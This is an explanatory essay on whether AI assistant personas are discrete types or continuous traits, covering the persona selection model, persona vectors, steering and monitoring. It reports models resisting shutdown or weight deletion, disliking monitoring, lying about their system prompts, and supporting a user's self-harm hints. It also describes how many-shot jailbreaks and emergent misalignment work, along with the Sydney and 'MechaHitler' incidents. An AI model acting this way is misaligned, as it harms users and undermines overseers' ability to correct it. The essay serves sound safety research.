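# Whether AI assistant personas are best modelled as discrete types or continuous traits

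## What a persona is, and what types and traits would mean

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. Users mostly meet the model as one character, the helpful assistant, but it can show other characters when someone prompts it, trains it further or puts it under pressure. Here, a persona means a recognisable set of dispositions, values and manner that a model shows in its responses. Researchers disagree on how best to describe personas. Personas might be distinct types with gaps between them, like chemical elements, or positions on continuous scales, like heights and weights. A model's behaviour might also depend so heavily on the situation that neither description is much use.

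Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, shows why the question is hard. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had other language models play the user in long conversations with it. When the simulated user wanted help with code, Llama stayed close to its usual professional manner for up to 15 turns. When the simulated user was in emotional distress, Llama gradually took on the role of a romantic companion and, according to an account of the same work by the AI company Anthropic, went on to support the user's hints at self-harm. The researchers also altered the numbers inside the model as it wrote, and when they pushed these far enough in one direction, Llama turned to mystical, poetic prose. These three behaviours could come from distinct characters or from the same few traits at different strengths, and the transcripts alone do not show which.

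### Where the character comes from

Training begins with next-word prediction. The developer runs a vast body of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, until it is good at guessing the next word or part of a word. A model at this stage is called a base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a gambling statute and the calendar for 2009, because it was continuing a web page rather than answering a question. Since the web has many kinds of authors, a model that predicts their text well also learns to write as many kinds of speakers, including heroes and villains.

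Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Lambert describes three parts: training on example questions and answers, training towards answers that people prefer, and training on tasks where a program can check the result. Given the same prompt about 2006, Tülu 3 405B, which has had this training, replied with two sentences giving Bush's name and his dates in office. Anthropic describes post-training as choosing one character from the many that the base model can play, an idea now known as the persona selection model.

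Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the model's weights, so its effects persist in every later conversation. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer or operator places before the conversation, and it does not change the weights. In Lambert's example, the prompt tells the model to answer in the style of a pirate, and the model does so only when that instruction is present.

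Activations are the lists of numbers inside a model that represent the text at one point of processing. Researchers can record them and compare them across conversations. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over many answers a model gave in one role to represent that role as a single point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Steering means adding a vector, a list of numbers of the same length, to the activations while the model writes. The activation h becomes h + αv, where v is the chosen direction and α sets the strength of the change. Lu and colleagues used this method to make Llama take on the mystic persona. Researchers call v a persona vector if moving along it strengthens or weakens a single trait, such as flattery.

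A persona is different from a role, which is a character that someone asks a model to play. A role may or may not change the model's deeper dispositions. Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B, a model from Alibaba, that it was a debugger, and then asked its name. It replied that it was Qwen, a large language model. When they steered it away from its default and repeated the instruction and question, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. The model kept the assistant persona while playing the role in the first answer, but showed little sign of that persona in the second. The 275 roles that Lu and colleagues tried therefore shouldn't be counted as 275 personas or types.

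### Types, traits and latent variables

A type is one of a limited number of distinct kinds, with few or no cases in between. A trait is a disposition that comes in degrees and can be measured on a scale.

Most readers will know both ideas from descriptions of people. The Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, a personality questionnaire, assigns people to one side of each of four divisions, such as introversion or extraversion and thinking or feeling. This gives each person one of sixteen four-letter codes, such as INTJ. Someone who leans slightly towards introversion gets the same letter, I, as someone who leans heavily towards it.

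The Big Five is the best-known trait model. As *Self‐Report Questionnaires to Measure Big Five Personality Traits in Children and Adolescents* recounts, it grew partly out of the study of the words that different languages have for people's characteristics, and partly out of factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions behind the answers to many questions. It places each person on five scales, whose ends carry these labels in Lambert's table:

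- Openness, from consistent to inventive
- Conscientiousness, from careless to dependable
- Extraversion, from solitary to outgoing
- Agreeableness, from self-interested to compassionate
- Neuroticism, from calm to nervous

Types and traits are both latent variables, unobserved quantities that researchers infer from patterns in what they observe. In a type model, the latent variable is categorical and represents which character the persona is. A trait model has one or more continuous latent variables, which represent, for example, how warm or cautious the persona is.

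The difference has a simple mathematical form. Suppose someone scores each conversation on k features, x₁ to xₖ, such as warmth, hedging and refusals. A type model says that the probability of a particular set of scores is

P(x₁, …, xₖ) = Σ_c P(c) · P(x₁ | c) · … · P(xₖ | c)

where c runs over the possible characters. In other words, a character turns up with probability P(c), and each feature then follows that character's habits. A trait model replaces the sum over characters with an integral over positions θ on the scales, with f(θ) as the density of cases at each position:

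P(x₁, …, xₖ) = ∫ f(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · … · P(xₖ | θ) dθ

In their textbook form, both models assume that the features are statistically independent among conversations with the same value of the latent variable. Suppose that warm conversations tend to contain few refusals. On a type model, this is because some characters are both warm and compliant while others are neither, so the link should disappear among conversations with a single character. On a trait model with one scale behind both features, the link should remain within any broad stretch of that scale.

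A type model can let each character vary a good deal around its own centre, so long as few cases fall between the centres. Discrete labels do not show that there are types underneath, because a continuous trait can also produce them. *Assessing Agreement between Multiple Raters with Missing Rating Information* describes both kinds of model for pathologists who grade breast tumours 1, 2 or 3. In the latent trait model, each tumour sample has a position on a hidden continuous scale, and the raters apply thresholds to turn that position into a grade. In the latent class model, each sample belongs to exactly one hidden category, and each category has its own probabilities of receiving each grade.

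Much research on personas sorts answers into categories chosen in advance. In the steering experiments of Lu and colleagues, another language model labelled the speaker of each answer as the Assistant, a human, a nonhuman entity or a mystic. This method would have produced four groups even if the answers varied smoothly from one to another. Telling underlying categories from underlying scales requires tests designed for that purpose. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the record of such tests on autism and ADHD.

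Both the type model and the trait model also assume that a persona is stable across situations. If an assistant's warmth in a coding session did not predict its warmth in a conversation about grief, neither a warmth score nor a character name would be useful, and it would be better to describe the situations.

### Three levels of the question

The question of whether personas are types or traits may be about how assistants differ from one another, such as Claude from Grok. It may also be about how a single model changes between prompts, over a long conversation or after further training, or about how a model's activations represent characters. Evidence on one of these questions does not automatically apply to the others.

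Psychologists have had the same problem with people. Lundh (2024), in *Person, Population, Mechanism*, separates research on populations, on individual persons and on the mechanisms inside them, and objects to answering questions about individuals with data about populations. In one of his examples, a randomised trial of a psychotherapy can establish that the treatment raises the chance of a good outcome across a group, but not which patients benefit or by what mechanism. The comparison with AI is loose because a developer can run the same model thousands of times and record its activations, which should make the mistake easier to avoid than it is with patients.

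Differences between assistants partly reflect company policy. Triantoro, in *AIs have ‘personalities’*, notes that Anthropic gives Claude principles that favour careful, measured answers, that xAI instructs Grok to be irreverent, and that OpenAI tunes ChatGPT to be broadly agreeable. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that someone scores thousands of conversations for irreverence on a scale from 0 to 10, and that Claude's fall between 1 and 4 and Grok's between 6 and 9. The scores would form two groups with a gap between them, but only because the two companies made different choices and neither built a product that scores 5. Within each product, the score might rise smoothly as the user's jokes get ruder. A type description would then suit the differences between the products, while a trait description would suit the changes within each of them.

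Real assistants may have fairly similar personas. Lu and colleagues compared the default activations of three models with those for 240 traits. Gemma's default was closest to traits such as calm and methodical, Qwen's to pensive and educational, and Llama's to strategic and patient. These look like differences of emphasis among three helpful, professional personas, but three models are far too few to show whether other assistants would fall between them.

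A smooth change inside a model can also produce an abrupt change in a single answer. Steering strength is continuous, but a model asked for its name must give one name or another, such as Qwen or Alex Carter. Across many answers the change looks gradual, since the share in a non-Assistant persona rose as Lu and colleagues steered the models further from their default. Supporters of either types or traits can therefore quote the same experiment.

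### What depends on the answer

A developer who wants to keep an assistant in character has to decide what to watch for. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on an alter ego called Sydney in 2023, which declared love for users and threatened blackmail, and how xAI's Grok for a short time sometimes called itself "MechaHitler". It also mentions subtler changes, such as when a model begins to flatter its users or make up facts. If personas change gradually, the developer can measure each trait during a conversation or training run and step in when a reading gets too high. If they switch suddenly, the readings may look normal until the switch, and the developer's time would probably be better spent searching for the prompts and training examples that trigger it.

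*Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* explains that, in psychiatric diagnosis, what counts as "too high" depends on whether a real category exists. If one does, it makes sense to look for the cut-off that separates its members from everyone else. If there is only a continuum, the cut-off has to come from outside considerations, such as who needs treatment. Lu and colleagues were working with a continuum when they limited how far a model's activations could move from the Assistant. They tried four limits and kept the one that best balanced reducing harmful answers with preserving the model's abilities. That is a sensible way to choose a limit, but it does not show where the Assistant stops and another character starts.

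The answer also matters for testing. If a model has one of a few characters, a handful of questions might identify which one, and the evaluator could then predict much of its behaviour that the questions didn't cover. If it has a set of separate traits, a good score for honesty may reveal little about its caution, and each trait needs its own test. Lambert reports that researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B into several personalities, including a sarcastic, a caring and a poetic one, and asked each where to buy steroids. Every version declined in its own tone, as one would expect if manner and refusal were separate traits. But this was only one question put to one small model, and someone who favours types could fairly reply that the underlying character stayed the same and the fine-tuning only changed how it talked. A better test would train one disposition and check whether untrained ones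 changed too.

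## The case for distinct types

If personas are types, training a model to show one disposition should change others, because each response is evidence about the kind of character who would give it. Someone who slips security flaws into a customer's code probably has other bad habits. A language model that has learned which habits go together in people should therefore pick up the others when a developer trains it on one. This idea grew out of an earlier view that a model has no particular character.

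### From simulators to the Assistant

The earlier idea comes from "Simulators" (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Janus, and from work on role play by Shanahan and colleagues (2023). *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes their shared view that a base model can produce many characters, and the prompt determines whether it produces a knowledgeable physician, a Shakespearean villain or a paranoid conspiracy theorist. None of these belongs to the model more than the others, and each lasts only as long as the text calls for it. This view is a poor basis for a theory of types, which must be few and recognisable when they recur.

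Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, keep the cast of characters but give one of them a special place. They credit the basic idea to Janus, Shanahan and several others. To show how text prediction leads a model to learn characters, they use a story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. Continuing the story well requires keeping track of what each of them wants and believes.

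A base model can already play an assistant if the prompt calls for one. Askell and colleagues showed this in 2021 with a prompt containing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant. Anthropic describes the Assistant before post-training as pure role play. The central claim of the persona selection model is that after post-training, the language model still predicts what a character, the Assistant, would write, but with a much more detailed representation of that character.

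The formal statement of the persona selection model treats post-training as reasoning from evidence. Pre-training, the stage of next-word prediction, gives the model a probability distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what the Assistant might be like. Training on a post-training example, which pairs an input with a response, raises the weight of the hypotheses on which the Assistant would respond that way and lowers the weight of the others. The result is a narrower distribution rather than a single character, so chance and the content of the conversation still affect which version of the Assistant appears. To predict what an AI assistant will do, one should ask what the Assistant would do, given how the model represents that character.

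### The view as a mixture

Marks and colleagues state their view in words. If the characters are separate, it amounts to a version of the type model's sum over characters c, in which x is now the conversation so far and y is a possible reply:

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) · P(y | x, c)

P(c | x) is the probability that conversation x evokes character c, and P(y | x, c) is the probability that c would then give reply y. Multiplying the two and summing over all characters gives the overall probability of y. Statisticians call this a mixture.

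An invented example shows how it behaves. Imagine a model that can play only two characters, a courteous professional who is rude in 2% of replies and a heckler who is rude in 60%. At the start of a conversation the professional has a probability of 95% and the heckler 5%. The chance that the first reply is rude is

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.049

or about 5%. Now suppose that a rude reply does turn up. It becomes part of the conversation, and the heckler was 30 times as likely as the professional to have written it (0.60 divided by 0.02). The odds on the heckler therefore rise from 1 to 19 up to 30 to 19, which is a probability of about 61%. The chance that the next reply is rude becomes

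0.388 × 0.02 + 0.612 × 0.60 ≈ 0.375

After a second rude reply, the odds in favour of the heckler are 900 to 19, a probability of about 98%. The chance of a third rude reply is then 59%, close to the heckler's own rate. The chance of a rude reply has risen from 5% to 59% in two replies, although neither character has changed.

Marks and colleagues explain along these lines how many-shot jailbreaks, in which someone fills the prompt with examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests, get round a model's safeguards. On the persona selection model, the examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. A weaker cue would multiply the odds by 1.1 or 1.2 instead of 30, so the same formula would produce a slow change.

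If a model's behaviour is a mixture of a courteous persona and a heckling one, its replies should fall into two groups, which a single smooth scale of rudeness would not predict. When the chance of rudeness is 37.5%, most replies should be courteous and a large minority should be heckling, with few in between. If the heckling persona has other habits, such as giving sloppy answers, those should appear in the same replies as the rudeness. Testing this requires looking at individual replies, because an average over many replies hides these patterns.

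### The evidence that a model plays a character

Marks and colleagues survey evidence from how models generalise from their training, how assistants behave, and what researchers find in the models' activations.

The case for distinct types relies most heavily on how models generalise from fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds. It then answered other questions as though it were in the nineteenth century, for instance by giving the number of US states as 38. Marks and colleagues reason that people who use those names are more likely to have lived then. They explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task leads to broadly harmful behaviour, in the same way.

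A model can learn how a persona behaves from descriptions as well as from examples. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, even though the training data contained no examples of this.

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it broadly misaligned. Inoculation prompting prevents this by changing the user's message in each example to ask for insecure code, while leaving the code itself the same. On the mixture view, this works because a malicious programmer is much more likely than a helpful one to write insecure code unasked, but both would write it on request. The altered examples therefore no longer favour the malicious character.

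The behavioural evidence is more anecdotal. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a common element of stories about AI takeover. It's hard to see why post-training would have rewarded any of these responses, but similar ones are easy to find in text by and about people and fictional machines.

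Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to break a model's activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active both when the model faces an ethical dilemma and when it processes a story about a character who faces one. When Templeton and colleagues strengthened features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm, the Assistant began to show those qualities. Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case this evidence makes their view look better supported than it is.

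These findings are fairly good evidence that the Assistant draws on characters in the training text, but much weaker evidence that those characters are separate. The features that Templeton and colleagues strengthened are traits, and many characters share them. The bird names look like better evidence that traits come bundled together, since vocabulary and geography changed together. But a date is a position on a continuous scale, so a model that has inferred a nineteenth-century speaker may have picked a point on that scale rather than one of a few kinds of person.

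The account may also be flexible enough to explain any behaviour. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. People rarely do that. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to combine two beliefs about the Assistant, that it says "no" to simple arithmetic questions and that it is knowledgeable, and did so badly. That could be right, but a theory that can explain odd behaviour as a poor portrayal of the Assistant needs to make some successful predictions.

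Marks and colleagues describe two ways of training a model to keep its system prompt confidential. The model can learn to say that it has no system prompt, or that it cannot disclose the contents. Only the first response is a lie, so learning it should make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things. That result would show that dispositions change together, but it would leave open whether they form a few fixed sets.

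### How much the Assistant explains

Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant explains everything an AI assistant does, and they describe a range of views on how much it leaves out. In the "shoggoth" view, at one end, an alien creature with its own goals wears the Assistant as a mask. In the operating system view, at the other end, the model is a neutral engine and all goals belong to the characters it runs. The "router" view falls in between, with a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to show. A router could keep users engaged by switching personas whenever one bored them, even if no persona had engagement as a goal.

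Their example of Alice and Bob shows why this matters for types. Alice knows about events up to 2025 and Bob only up to 2020. Suppose developers take a model that can play both characters and train it to answer questions well but deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might keep playing Alice, who acquires a new disposition to lie about this one subject. Or it might change characters, playing Alice most of the time and Bob when the Olympics come up. Bob's denial wouldn't be a lie, because he doesn't know about those Games. The transcripts could be identical in both cases, but a developer who monitored the model for signs of dishonesty might detect only the first.

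One experiment is some evidence against a clean division into characters, because the Assistant's preferences affected text written in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message in which the user was flipping a coin to decide between a harmless problem about dice and a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model made the coin land on the dice problem 88% of the time and on the poisoning script 1% of the time, while its base model typically gave each outcome of such flips about even odds.

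Marks and colleagues think that the Assistant's traits may leak into other personas, or that the model may have learned to tell stories that turn out the way the Assistant would like. The first explanation is a problem for the view that dispositions come only in whole characters, but the second is compatible with it, because the characters would remain separate and only the plot would change.

### Why a distribution does not imply gaps

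A distribution over personas does not imply gaps between them. Adult heights have a distribution too, but no height separates one kind of person from another. The mixture formula sums over separate characters, but someone who doubts that they are separate could replace the sum with an integral and keep nearly everything else in the persona selection model.

Citing the persona selection model as evidence for discrete types goes further than Marks and colleagues do, since their text never claims that there are gaps between personas. The hypotheses about the Assistant in their formal statement concern whether it is helpful, rude or manipulative, all of which are matters of degree. They describe fine-tuning on insecure code as increasing the weight of certain personality traits. They also say that the model does not imply that the Assistant is a single, coherent persona across contexts. Alice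 and Bob are separate characters, but they illustrate a point about deception.

The word "selection" may be partly misleading. In the mixture formula, training could change either P(c | x), the probability of each character, or P(y | x, c), how each character responds. Pure selection would change only the first. Marks and colleagues discuss a strict version of this view, in which fine-tuning only updates the probabilities of hypotheses the base model already had, and they judge it somewhat too strong for the evidence. Post-training teaches the Assistant things that no character in the training text knew, such as Anthropic's format for using software tools. Minder and colleagues found some features specific to the post-trained model, though fewer than 1% of the total. If training can change characters as well as select among them, it could in principle produce intermediate ones.

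### Beckmann and Butlin's regions

Beckmann and Butlin are committed to natural boundaries between personas. They want to know which entities associated with language models, if any, we should count as minds, and things that blend into one another are hard to count. They therefore require a persona to be stable enough to identify again later, and coherent enough in its beliefs, values and traits to interpret as a character. They also argue for three hypotheses about what underlies personas in a model's activations.

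The first argument is that persona vectors are gateway features, single directions that shape behaviour across most, if not all, contexts. Fine-tuning on insecure code could hardly have taught a model to give harmful answers about medicine, politics and dinner guests. The model must already have been capable of those answers, and the training brought them out by moving it along one direction. Steering experiments fit this account. Steering works best in a narrow band of middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones, as expected if the persona has to be in place before the model determines what kind of response to give.

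The gateway may also affect a model's preferences. Gilg and colleagues found a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, it is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. In an "evil" persona, it becomes strongly active for phishing. The persona therefore seems to change what the model prefers, not just how it expresses a fixed preference. This makes a persona more than a style, but it doesn't make it a type. A developer can steer along a direction by any amount, so someone who favours traits could accept the whole hypothesis.

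The second hypothesis is that persona vectors form a persona space with few dimensions, in which a position describes the model's overall dispositions. Beckmann and Butlin rely on Lu and colleagues' map of roles, and they acknowledge that such a space still does not provide anything discrete.

Discreteness comes from the third hypothesis, which is that the space contains basins of attraction, regions that the model tends to enter and is hard to push out of. Moving between basins is a change of character, whereas moving within one is more like a change of mood. Beckmann and Butlin therefore accept that the space is continuous but claim that it has natural boundaries. If nearly all of a trait model's density f(θ) lay in a few separate clumps, an integral over positions would give almost the same answer as a sum over characters, and the dispute between types and traits would be about the shape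 of f.

A region looks like a basin if the model tends to converge on it, which makes it "privileged", and resists leaving it, which makes it "sticky". To count as a persona, the region must also lead to a broad and coherent range of behaviour in unrelated contexts. There is partial evidence for three candidates.

They are most confident about the assistant persona. Post-training concentrates the model's behaviour there, and they argue that the model leaves it only under pressure from the conversation. But that pressure can be fairly ordinary. In conversations that Lu and colleagues ran, a user in emotional distress was enough to draw Llama away. A model whose persona varied continuously would also stay put until something moved it. To show that the assistant persona is a basin, researchers would need to find that the model returns to it after small pushes but not after pushes past some size.

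The second candidate is the evil persona of emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice and on advice about extreme sports, and found that both kinds of training moved the models in highly correlated directions. Beckmann and Butlin take this as convergence on a single region. The correlation is suggestive because the datasets had so little in common, but it doesn't show that the models end up in the same place, or that they cross a boundary to get there. Beckmann and Butlin also cite evidence that a model is hard to bring back from this persona, which bears more directly on stickiness.

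The third character is Aura. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed this name for the conscious being that people who email him believe they have brought out through long interaction with a chatbot. Lu and colleagues produced something similar in Qwen 3 32B by gradually asking it to attend to its own experience. Chua and colleagues did so by fine-tuning a model on 600 short questions and answers in which it claimed to be conscious. The model also came to dislike monitoring and shutdown, to want autonomy and to claim moral status. The claim to be conscious didn't include any of these attitudes, so they seem to come with it as parts of a single character.

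The recording of Qwen's activations supports the case less well. Beckmann and Butlin note that the model hovered within a range rather than at a point, and they conclude that Aura must be a region. But they also report that the model drifted steadily away from the assistant over the conversation. A boundary between two basins should produce a period of resistance followed by a faster change, so a steady drift looks more like movement along a scale. Their two small experiments concern how Aura persists from one turn to the next, and don't test whether it has a boundary.

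### Shallow roles and deeper personas

Beckmann and Butlin argue that a model can play hundreds of parts and still have only three basins, because most parts are just roles, shallow sets of dispositions that sit on top of a persona. A model can play Charles Darwin, for example, but they see no reason to think that it has a Darwin persona.

Proponents of distinct types have evidence that models can adopt a character at different depths. Sturgeon and colleagues had models play historical figures, using prompts, examples and ordinary fine-tuning. The performances were convincing, but the models' internal representations of which statements are true stayed largely intact. Emergent misalignment changed those representations more broadly. Berczi and Kim found a similar contrast with Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. A helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests,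 but when researchers induce the character deeply, the model stops refusing and moves towards the evil region.

The distinction between personas and roles is the best part of the case for types, because it explains how roles can vary continuously even if there are only a few personas. But if every character that falls between two basins is "only a role", no intermediate case could be evidence against the theory. Beckmann and Butlin can avoid this problem by using separate criteria for what counts as a role, such as whether the model still refuses harmful requests or still represents the same statements as true. Researchers could then induce the Voldemort character to many depths and see whether refusals and truth representations change together at one depth or fade at different rates.

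### The objection from self-models

A more basic objection is that it is a mistake to look for characters on a list. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Douglas and colleagues (2026) on the different conceptions a model could have of its own identity. People form their self-conceptions partly by inference from what they remember doing, but it would be odd to describe this as gradually working out which of a fixed set of personalities they have. They also reflect on what they learn about themselves, notice contradictions and revise their view. If models can do some of this, they may arrive at self-conceptions that no character in the training text had, especially since no human character has had to think about being copied or restarted.

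Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, give this objection some experimental support. They trained versions of five openly available models to hold that "I" refers to one of five things: the model's weights, the process now running, the family of related models, its goal or its preferences. For each self-conception they used 1,200 short dialogues, filtered to remove any preference, intention or value judgement. They then described to the models a maintainer who proposed to end one of the five things and leave the others alone.

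The models became more protective of whatever they had learned to identify with. Versions that identified with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. The increase was 52 points for the running process and only 8 for the goal. Self-protection did not rise in general, since 14 of the 20 changes that concerned something other than what the model had learned to identify with were decreases.

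Hao and Ho also asked the models to approve a shutdown in which the maintainer would delete their weights and hand their work to a substitute. Versions that identified with their weights approved in 74% of responses when the substitute was an identical copy, but in 18% when it was an unrelated model. They behaved more as if they had worked out what their new self-conceptions implied than as if they were playing a stock character with a fear of death, who would presumably object in both cases.

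Marks and colleagues can answer that the dialogues are further evidence about who the Assistant is, since the Pangolin experiment already showed that a model can act on plain statements about the character it plays. This answer works, but it makes it hard to keep the list of types short. A character who believes "I am my weight file" is hardly familiar from fiction, and a model could presumably combine that belief with a warm manner or a cold one. Each new self-conception that training can install multiplies the number of possible characters.

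The results also contrast with those of Chua and colleagues, where a claim to be conscious brought a whole set of attitudes with it. Hao and Ho changed one thing and got a fairly specific effect, as one might expect if that thing were an adjustable part of a persona. But they tested only single-message scenarios with labelled options, and they chose the five self-conceptions themselves, so the experiment can't show whether there are stable intermediate ones. Some self-conceptions may well be more stable than others. For example, a model that thinks of itself as one continuous being will keep meeting evidence that it forgets each conversation, and may have to give the idea up. If reflection tended to lead models to a few self-conceptions that survive such evidence, there would still be types, but models would have reached them through reflection rather than selected them from their training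 text.

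## The case for continuous traits

If every new combination of manner, values and self-conception counts as another type, the list of types becomes too long to be useful. Researchers who use traits instead measure how strongly each character shows a shared set of dispositions. *Persona Cartography* (Baines et al., 2026) treats a persona as a position in a space of behavioural traits. On this view, a flatterer and a frank adviser can be the same assistant at two points on one scale, and a developer can reduce the flattery without changing the rest of the character.

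Describing personas by continuous traits works only if the traits are graded, so that an assistant can be slightly or moderately flattering as well as very flattering or not flattering at all. The traits also have to be fairly separate. If more flattery always brought more dishonesty, coldness and carelessness, the flattery scale would measure how much of a single bad character was present, which is close to what supporters of types believe.

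### Extracting a persona vector

Much of the evidence that traits are graded comes from persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Their method needs only the name of a trait and a description of it, and a program does the rest:

1. A language model reads the description and writes pairs of opposed system prompts. For "impolite", one prompt in a pair might tell the model to be harsh and not to soften its language, and the other to stay polite and respectful.
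2. It also writes questions that give the trait a chance to appear without asking for it.
3. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and another model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait.
4. The program averages the activations over the answers that show the trait, does the same for the answers that don't, and subtracts the second average from the first.

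The result is the persona vector:

v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

Suppose a model's activations have three numbers instead of thousands, and average (4, 1, 3) over its flattering answers and (1, 1, −1) over its frank ones. Subtracting the frank average from the flattering one gives v = (3, 0, 4). The middle number is 0 because it is the same in both averages, perhaps because it represents the topic of the questions. Dividing v by its length, √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5, gives u = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1 and is easier to work with.

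This procedure would produce a vector even if flattery were all or nothing, because any two groups of answers have averages, and one average can always be subtracted from the other. The selection of examples also favours the extremes. When Lu and colleagues used the method, they kept a trait only if at least ten pairs of opposed prompts gave scores that differed by at least 50 points on a 100-point scale. A persona vector therefore shows that the two ends differ, but further experiments are needed to find out whether anything lies between them.

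### Steering and monitoring

Steering is one such experiment. In the formula h + αv, the strength α can take any value, so a researcher can try a little of a trait, then more, then a negative amount. Suppose the invented model is writing an answer with activation h = (2, 5, 1). Adding u at a strength of 2.5 gives

(2, 5, 1) + 2.5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (3.5, 5, 3)

Monitoring uses the same vector without changing anything. The researcher multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in u and adds up the results. This is the projection of h onto u, and it measures how far the activation lies along the direction of the trait. Before steering, the projection is

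(2 × 0.6) + (5 × 0) + (1 × 0.8) = 2.0

The frank answers average −0.2 on this measure and the flattering ones average 4.8, so this answer is a little less than halfway between them. After steering, its projection is 4.5, close to the average for flattering answers.

Steering a model with a persona vector raises the projection onto that vector by exactly the steering strength. This follows from arithmetic and doesn't show that the model's text becomes more flattering in the same proportion. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues mathematically that persona changes are approximately linear, but it assumes that adding a persona vector brings the trait's score close to its maximum. That assumption concerns the top of the scale, and only experiments can show what steering at half strength does.

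Anthropic reports experiments on two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the vector for "evil" made a model talk about unethical acts, the vector for sycophancy made it flatter the user, and the vector for hallucination made it invent facts. The vectors thus affect the traits they are meant to represent, and aren't just correlated with them. The researchers also tried politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. To test whether the vectors could be used for monitoring, they wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The projection onto the trait's vector predicted how the model would behave before it began to answer.

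Vectors may also reveal dispositions that conversation does not. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) use them to audit open models because, they argue, prompting alone doesn't show which behaviours a model hides or resists.

### A map of persona space

Chen and colleagues started from traits they had chosen. Lu and colleagues instead had models play as many characters as possible and looked for the scales on which the characters differed most.

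The researchers worked with Claude Sonnet 4 to draw up the 275 roles, which include a gamer, an oracle and a hive. Claude wrote five system prompts for each role. The researchers paired each prompt with 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each produced 1,200 replies per role.

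Another model classified each reply as playing the role fully, playing it while still identifying as an AI, or not playing it at all. Lu and colleagues discarded the replies in the last group and averaged the activations separately for the other two. The robot role could therefore appear on the map twice, as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot".

They then applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining spread, and so on. These directions are called components. The fewer components it takes to capture most of the spread, the fewer scales are needed to describe how the characters differ. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with persona vectors for 240 traits. The table gives the number of components that accounted for 70% of the variance among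 the role vectors and among the trait vectors.

| Model | Role vectors | Components for roles | Components for traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 7 |

These numbers are small for spaces with thousands of dimensions, but Llama requires almost five times as many components for its roles as Gemma does. "A few scales" is therefore a fair summary for Gemma but somewhat understates the number for Llama.

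The first component is much the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans are at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants are at the other. Lu and colleagues measured how closely each role's vector lined up with the component in each model, and the correlation between these figures was above 0.92 for every pair of models.

The models agree less after the first component. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs roughly from collective beings, such as swarms and hives, to individuals, such as teenagers and amateurs, and the two models' versions correlate at 0.89. Gemma's second component seems to run from informal to systematic roles. On the third component, even Qwen and Llama correlate at only 0.56. Models may therefore share one large scale but differ in their smaller ones, which would make it hard to draw up a standard list of traits for all assistants.

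The traits gave more consistent results, with correlations between models of at least 0.70 on each of the first three components. The first component runs roughly from conscientious to impulsive, with calm and methodical near the conscientious end and flippant and mercurial near the impulsive end. Lu and colleagues built the role and trait maps from different prompts, so it is encouraging that the main scale of each map has qualities expected of an assistant at one end.

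The default assistant lies at an extreme of the first role component. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, it is only 0.03 from one end. On the other nine components that Lu and colleagues checked, it is between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end. A proponent of the trait view can therefore describe the assistant as extreme in one respect and moderate in most others. The generalist role is among the closest to it in all three models, which fits that description.

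Principal components can summarise clustered points as well as evenly spread ones, so the map doesn't establish whether there are gaps between personas. Averaging could also hide gaps. If a model answered half the questions as a sober lawyer and half as a theatrical one, its average for "lawyer" would fall between the two, even if no single reply mixed them. Separating replies that fully play the role from those that only partly play it reduces this problem, but a plot of individual replies would be better evidence of whether any fall in the middle of the map.

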